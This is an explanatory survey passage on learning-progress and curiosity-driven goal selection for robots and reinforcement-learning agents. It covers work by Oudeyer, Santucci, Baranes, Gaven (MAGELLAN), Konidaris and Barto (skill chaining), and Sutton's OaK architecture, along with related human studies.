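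Real robots can fall into the trap without any coins. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) imagine a robot that seeks unpredictable outcomes and discovers that it can run into a wall at high speed. The bounce follows the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the wall and the robot's body, so the robot keeps crashing.

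### Comparing like with like

A robot that switches between activities can easily mismeasure its progress. Suppose its average prediction error is 0.8 when it tries to grip objects and 0.2 when it watches a moving light. If it compares its latest errors with the ones just before, switching from gripping to watching looks like an improvement of 0.6, although the robot has learned nothing. Rewarding this apparent improvement would encourage it to keep switching.

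Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within the same kind of situation:

1. The robot stores each experience, including what it sensed, what it did and what happened next.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region contains more than a set number of them, the robot splits it at some value of one sensor reading or motor setting. It chooses the split that leaves the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
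3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Progress in a region is the average error a short time ago minus the average error now. Each average typically covers about 25 predictions, and the two are 15 predictions apart.
4. The robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region that each belongs to, and takes the action whose region has shown the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead.

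They tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. At each step, the robot set its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, then predicted its distance from the toy. When the pitch was in one range, the toy moved at random. In a second range, the toy jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. At all other pitches, the toy stood still and the distance depended on how the robot drove.

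The robot tried all pitches equally for about 250 steps. It then concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict, and later moved on to driving around the stationary toy. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random. It first divided its experiences by pitch, although no one had told it that pitch mattered more than wheel speed.

At first, the robot that chose actions at random did better, because a third of its actions gave it practice with the stationary toy while the curious robot was still busy with the jumping one. After about 3,000 actions, the curious robot switched to the stationary toy and soon overtook the random one. Over 100 runs, the curious robot learned to predict the effects of its driving about 2.6 times as fast as the random one. A robot that always chose the action with the largest expected error spent its time on situations where it had nothing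 to learn.

In a second experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put an Aibo robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, bash or look at. The robot also started with situations that were easy to learn and gradually moved to harder ones.

### From predictions to skills

An agent can get better at prediction without becoming more skilled. For example, a robot can learn to predict that a certain throw will miss the bucket without ever getting the ball in. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore distinguish *knowledge-based* measures, which compare the agent's predictions with what happens, from *competence-based* measures, which compare its goals with what it achieves.

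*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) measures learning progress by how much a robot's competence at reaching goals improves. The robot divides the space of possible goals into regions, such as parts of the area its hand can reach. It picks goals from regions where its competence has been improving and experiments with movements to reach them. Baranes and Oudeyer found that this can be much faster than exploring the movements directly. A robot usually has many ways of producing the same result, just as many action sequences in the two-room gridworld end in the same cell, so exploring by goal keeps it from spending most of its time on different ways to reach the same few places.

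In *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018), a robot used a single policy to pursue several kinds of goals. It chose goals by the *absolute value* of its learning progress, so it was as likely to practice a goal when its success rate was falling as when it was rising. The robot worked through goals of increasing complexity and returned to those it was forgetting. It also coped with distracting goals and with changes to its body.

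### Which signal teaches a robot arm fastest?

*Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?* (Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2013) compared several signals on the same problem. A simulated arm with two joints had eight objects to reach for. Two were easy and took fewer than 2,000 trials to learn, two were difficult and took more than 20,000, and four were out of reach. The arm had a separate expert for each object, and a selector that learned from the signal under test chose which expert to train on each trial. The selector had 400,000 trials to bring average success on the four reachable objects to 95%.

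The most successful signal came from a predictor whose only input was which object the arm was about to reach for. Before each trial, it estimated the probability P that the arm would reach the object. The selector received a reward of 1 − P if the arm succeeded and 0 if it failed.

| How the selector chose | Result |
|---|---|
| Surprise at success, predicted from the task alone | 95% after about 130,000 trials |
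| At random | 93% at the end |
| Error in predicting the arm's next position | 91% at the end |

The results are averages over 180 runs. Position error did no better than chance because the arm could reach surprising positions while trying for any object, including those out of reach. The selector therefore trained all eight experts about equally often.

Santucci and colleagues also tried predicting success from the arm's position at each step, with or without its planned movement. Some of these predictors learned so slowly that the selector kept training experts for easy objects the arm had already mastered. Others learned faster than the arm, so the reward disappeared while the arm still needed practice. The predictor that received only the task as input avoided both problems, because it could predict success only once the arm succeeded reliably.

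When the researchers rewarded improvement in prediction instead of surprise, the same predictor still gave the best results. But learning was slower on average and more sensitive to the predictor's learning rate, taking about 150,000 trials at the best rate. Signals based on improvement were also weaker and noisier than those based on surprise.

Surprise beat learning progress in this experiment, but none of the tasks had random outcomes. If the arm succeeds with probability p, the surprise signal averages p(1 − P), which becomes p(1 − p), the medium-difficulty score, once the prediction P is accurate. This signal works well if every activity is either impossible or learnable almost to perfection. An object that the arm could reach only half the time, however much it practised, would have kept a score of 0.25 indefinitely. Santucci and colleagues included the improvement signals because of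 this known weakness, but the experiment did not test whether those signals avoid it.

Another signal they tested is the error δ, the gap between what happened and what an expert expected. Each expert already calculates δ in order to learn, so the signal needs no separate predictor. Baldassarre and Mirolli had used it in the robot with a childhood, where the selector favoured experts that were improving. When an expert's success rate is steady, lucky and unlucky outcomes cancel out and δ averages about zero. While the expert is improving, its results keep exceeding its expectations, so the average is positive. In the arm experiment, this signal performed about as well as most of the other competence-based measures of improvement.

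### Do people follow their progress?

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let 382 people choose freely among four activities for 250 trials. Each activity was a family of cartoon monsters, and participants guessed which of two foods a monster liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the answer. In the next, they also differed in a second, irrelevant feature. In the hardest learnable family, the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the last, the answer was random.

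The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as possible for a test. The other 186 could do as they liked. The test group spent 37% of their time on the random family, compared with 23% for the free group. Even so, 88 people in the test group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the free group. Telling people to learn made them more ambitious, but it also led some of them to spend time on random events that could not be learned.

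To find out what guided each person's choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a score:

score = w₁ × recent success rate + w₂ × recent change in success rate

They then found the weights that best predicted the person's choices. Using both parts gave the best fit for 71% of the test group and 74% of the free group, after allowing for the extra weight. People therefore seem to track both how good their performance is and how it is changing, without being told to.

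Some participants mainly chose families where they often failed, while others mainly followed progress. Of those who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who sought out failure. The two groups differed largely in how long they stayed with the random monsters. But the researchers did not assign people to strategies, and someone who learns quickly has more progress to follow, so ability may explain part of the gap.

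### Noisy measurements and untried goals

An agent has to estimate its success rate from a limited number of attempts, and random variation can look like progress. Suppose the robot compares its last 20 coin guesses with the 20 before. The two success rates will differ by about 0.13 on average, which is over 40% of the real progress on the blocks. Using 500 guesses in each group reduces the average difference to about 0.025. But the robot then needs 1,000 attempts to measure progress once, and it could fully learn a simple skill in that time.

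Taking absolute values makes the noise more harmful. Random rises and falls cancel out over time if the robot keeps the sign, but they all count as progress if it drops the sign. An agent that uses absolute values to detect forgetting therefore needs more careful measurements.

An agent can't measure its learning progress on a goal until it has explored that goal a little. In the 2013 chapter that describes the child and the book, Oudeyer and colleagues call this a circular problem, because the agent is meant to use learning progress to choose what to explore. If there are more goals than it could ever sample, it needs another way to choose among them. They suggest borrowing limits from child development, such as a body whose abilities mature gradually, and guidance from other people.

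A simpler solution is to give new goals a provisional score. In *Intrinsic Motivations for Forming Actions and Producing Goal Directed Behaviour*, Benureau, Das and colleagues (2011) did this with a simulated iCub, a humanoid robot. When the robot first produced a result, such as opening a box, that result became a task with half the average interest of the others. In later trials, the task's interest depended on the trend in the robot's last five prediction errors. The robot could open a red box with a button that stayed in one place, and a green box with a button that moved between trials. Its interest in the red box rose early and soon disappeared, while its interest in the green box rose more slowly and lasted longer.

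People may use novelty in a similar way. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave 102 children a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. The children tended to choose activities that were more novel and offered more learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* reports an earlier experiment in which progress influenced how long participants stayed with an activity, while novelty and expected progress influenced what they chose next.

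### Predicting progress from similar goals

An agent can also estimate progress on an untried goal from its results on similar ones. For example, a robot that has just learned to stack red blocks can probably stack blue ones. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make such estimates for an agent whose goals are written in words.

The agent is itself a language model that learns by reinforcement learning. A second copy of the model reads a goal g, and a small network attached to it predicts C(g), the agent's probability of success. The predictor trains on the results of recent attempts. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, a result on one goal also changes the predictions for its neighbours. The system keeps older versions of the predictor and calculates

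progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

It can do this for any goal that someone can put into words, including one the agent has never attempted. At first, the agent chooses goals at random. By the end of training, it makes 80% of its choices in proportion to estimated progress and the rest at random.

Gaven and colleagues compared this with four other ways of measuring progress:

- testing the agent regularly on every goal;
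- testing it on a sample of goals from groups defined by an expert;
- using only the results of its ordinary practice, separately for each goal;
- using only the results of practice, averaged over each expert-defined group.

Testing every goal is accurate but slow. With 1,000 goals and 20 attempts at each, one round takes 20,000 attempts. Relying on practice needs no extra attempts, but it misses improvements on goals the agent hasn't practised lately. Grouping goals reduces both problems, provided the expert has chosen the groups well.

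The researchers compared the methods in Little-Zoo, a text-only world they built with hidden families of related goals. Among the methods that weren't given expert-defined groups of goals, only MAGELLAN led the agent to master every goal, and it did about as well as a method that had the groups. It also predicted the agent's success on new goals, so the agent could fit them into its practice as the researchers added them.

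The predictor worked poorly if only the small network learned and the language model's weights stayed fixed. This makes sense, because goals with similar wording, such as "lift the cup" and "lift the car", can differ greatly in difficulty, and only experience with the particular robot shows that one of them is impossible. Little-Zoo is a favourable test in this respect, since its designers built it around common-sense relationships.

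### Progress towards something useful

Learning progress measures how fast the agent is improving at a skill, not whether the skill is useful, so Zhang and colleagues used a language model to filter out trivial tasks.

Animals may decide what to learn, and when, using two kinds of reward, only one of which fades with learning. *Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements* (Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre, 2013) proposes that unexpected events and biological rewards such as food both trigger bursts of the brain chemical dopamine. The response to an event fades as the animal learns to cause it reliably, so the animal stops practising. If the skill later helps it get food, the animal starts using it again, because the reward for food does not fade. In the paper's simulations, a robot had to learn several skills and combine them to obtain rewards. In the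 more complex conditions, only the robot with both kinds of reward performed well.

This approach needs an extrinsic reward to show which skills are worth using. Belikov suggests making the environment more demanding. If energy is limited, an agent cannot repeat one comfortable behaviour for ever, so it has to keep learning things that help it survive. Belikov also expects agents to need several complementary intrinsic rewards, because each one alone can stop producing new behaviour. These are proposals for experiments, and they do not specify how to weight the rewards.

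Usefulness also affects when to stop practising. Suppose a task needs ten skills in a row, and each works 90% of the time. The whole sequence succeeds only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Raising each skill to 99% would increase that to 90%. But each skill would improve by only 9 percentage points, so an agent that favours activities where it is improving quickly might switch to a new one, even though a little more practice on all ten skills would help the task far more.

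### Goals that depend on other goals

An agent can often use learning progress to put goals in a workable order without any information about how they are related. Suppose an agent in the two-room gridworld starts each attempt in a random cell of the left room and has 200 steps to reach either the doorway or G. Moving at random, it reaches the doorway on about one attempt in four but almost never reaches G, so it sees progress on the doorway first. Once it can use "go to the doorway" as an option, it gets into the right room much more often, and its success at reaching G can start to rise.

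An agent that drops a goal for lack of progress must be willing to try it again, because an activity that is impossible today can become learnable later. Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan give the example of tennis, which a baby can't learn before it can grasp objects. Until then, its progress on tennis is zero, the same as its progress on controlling the clouds. An agent that permanently dropped every goal with no progress would never learn tennis.

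Konidaris and Barto (2009), in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, built the dependencies into the options themselves by working backwards from a goal. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The agent creates an option that ends at the goal and learns a policy for it.
2. It learns which states the option can reliably start from, using its successful and unsuccessful runs as examples.
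3. It creates another option that ends anywhere in that set of starting states, and repeats the process for the new option.

Suppose each option in the two-room gridworld can reliably cover 10 steps. The option that ends at G can start in any cell up to 10 steps away. The next option ends in any of those cells and extends the chain to cells 20 steps from G. The doorway is 15 steps from G, so this option can take the agent through it without stopping. A third option extends the chain to 30 steps, which covers every cell, including S.

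Skill chaining therefore makes sure that each option ends where another can take over, rather than looking for bottlenecks. This is especially useful in continuous environments where no single policy is easy to learn for the whole task. Konidaris and Barto tested it in a game where the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a hole, and it did better than learning without options. Like the comparison of successful and failed paths, skill chaining can't start until the agent has reached the goal at least once. It also builds the chain for that goal, so options near G may be of little use if the goal moves to another room.

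### When a mastered skill is the right choice

Reaching a goal may depend on what the agent has already done in the same attempt. Suppose the doorway has a locked door, and a button in the left room opens it. The agent has mastered pressing the button, so its progress on that goal is zero. It is still improving at reaching G, but only when the door is open. A selector that uses only progress on each goal would choose G even with the door shut, and the agent would fail every time.

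*GRAIL* (Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2016) describes a robot system that discovers goals by noticing changes it causes in its surroundings, then uses a competence-based signal to choose which goals to practise. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (Santucci and colleagues, 2019) extends this approach to goals with prerequisites by treating goal selection as a reinforcement learning problem. In that problem, each action is a choice of goal, the state includes what the agent has already achieved, and the reward is improvement in competence.

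With this change, the selector can learn to press the button. Suppose practising G with the door open brings a progress reward of 0.3, and γ is 0.9. If we count only that next attempt, pressing the button first has a value of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while trying G with the door shut has a value of 0. The value of progress on one goal spreads back to the goals that make it possible, just as the value of G spreads back through the cells that lead to it.

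Prerequisites can also change. If somebody moves the lock to a different button, a robot that had stored a fixed sequence would keep pressing the old one. The selector keeps updating its values, so pressing the old button loses value and other choices become competitive again. Later systems in this line, including *H-GRAIL* (Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025), address such changes together with the discovery of new goals. The robot has to notice that the relationship between two skills has changed, even though it can still perform each of them, and it needs enough attempts to tell a real change from a few unlucky failures.

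CODE-SHARP instead has a language model write each skill's prerequisites into the skill as conditions. The agent then doesn't have to discover them by trial and error, but this works only if the conditions are correct and stay correct.

### Skills that fade

A neural network that learns one task can lose its ability at another, because both tasks use the same weights. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner used a separate predictor for each region partly to avoid this. An agent that uses one network for all its skills has to check for skills it is forgetting and practise them again.

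Suppose the robot's success with the ball falls from 0.95 to 0.65 while it practises stacking. Its learning progress on the ball is −0.3, so a robot that seeks the highest progress will avoid the ball and may forget the skill completely. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that an agent should ignore the sign of learning progress, as CURIOUS does. The ball then scores 0.3, the same as a skill that improved by 0.3, and the robot returns to it.

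Chartouny and colleagues cite evidence that people also explore more when things get worse. In an earlier experiment, participants made exploratory choices about 5% of the time in a stable environment. Three or four trials after the task changed, the figure rose to 40%, then gradually fell back. Chartouny and colleagues also note that researchers calculate learning progress from different quantities, including prediction error, success rate and model precision. They call for experiments that compare the resulting formulas on the same human task.

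The absolute value draws attention to a skill only while it is getting worse. If success with the ball falls to 0.2 and stays there, the score returns to zero, and the robot can no longer tell the lost skill from one that was always hard. Recording its best past performance would solve this. The robot also can't detect a decline in a skill it never tests, so it needs some random practice or occasional checks. MAGELLAN can sometimes infer the decline from similar goals, but only if the agent has tried some of them recently.

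### Adding and removing options over a lifetime

An agent needs separate measures for deciding which options to practise and which to keep. Once it has mastered "go to the doorway", more practice brings no further progress, but it may still use the option every day.

Keeping every option makes later learning harder. By Li and colleagues' measure, the doorway option lowers the learning difficulty from 116 to 80 for an agent that starts at S, but each extra option that doesn't shorten the solution adds 16. Three such options raise it to 128, so the agent would be better off with no options.

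The agent could therefore track how much each option contributes and remove those that hinder it more than they help. But counting how often it uses each option would be misleading. The agent may rarely choose an option directly but still depend on it inside other options, and one that it needs once a year may be the only way out of a dangerous situation. The agent could keep such an option but limit where it is available, which reduces the number of choices elsewhere. Sometimes it should repair an option rather than remove it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which the agent has to push and jiggle.

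Richard Sutton, who helped to introduce options in 1999, has proposed a design in which an agent manages this whole cycle for as long as it runs. Sutton presented it in 2025 as *The OaK Architecture*, where OaK stands for "options and knowledge". The agent does all of the following continually:

1. It constructs new *features*, which are quantities calculated from its experience, such as whether it is in the doorway.
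2. It ranks the features by how useful they have been.
3. For each of the best features, it sets itself the subtask of reaching a state where that feature is high, while still taking the main reward into account.
4. It learns an option for each subtask and a model that predicts what the option will do.
5. It plans with those models to improve its behaviour.
6. It keeps track of which features, options and models have helped, and replaces those that have not.

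The subtasks in step 3 are reward-respecting, like the one that led an agent to go around a field of penalties on its way to a doorway. The researchers chose the doorway in that experiment, but an OaK agent would have to come up with the feature "in the doorway" itself and find out from its own planning that it was useful. The agent would discard a feature that never led to a useful option.

OaK covers creation and deletion more fully than the systems that choose goals by learning progress, but it is an untested research plan. MAGELLAN shows how an agent can choose among many goals, but its researchers supplied those goals. CODE-SHARP's language model invents goals, and the system adds a skill only after the agent has made measurable progress on it. According to Sutton, the full OaK design still needs neural networks that can keep learning for a lifetime without losing what they know or becoming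 unable to learn more, and a reliable way for agents to construct new features worth turning into subtasks.
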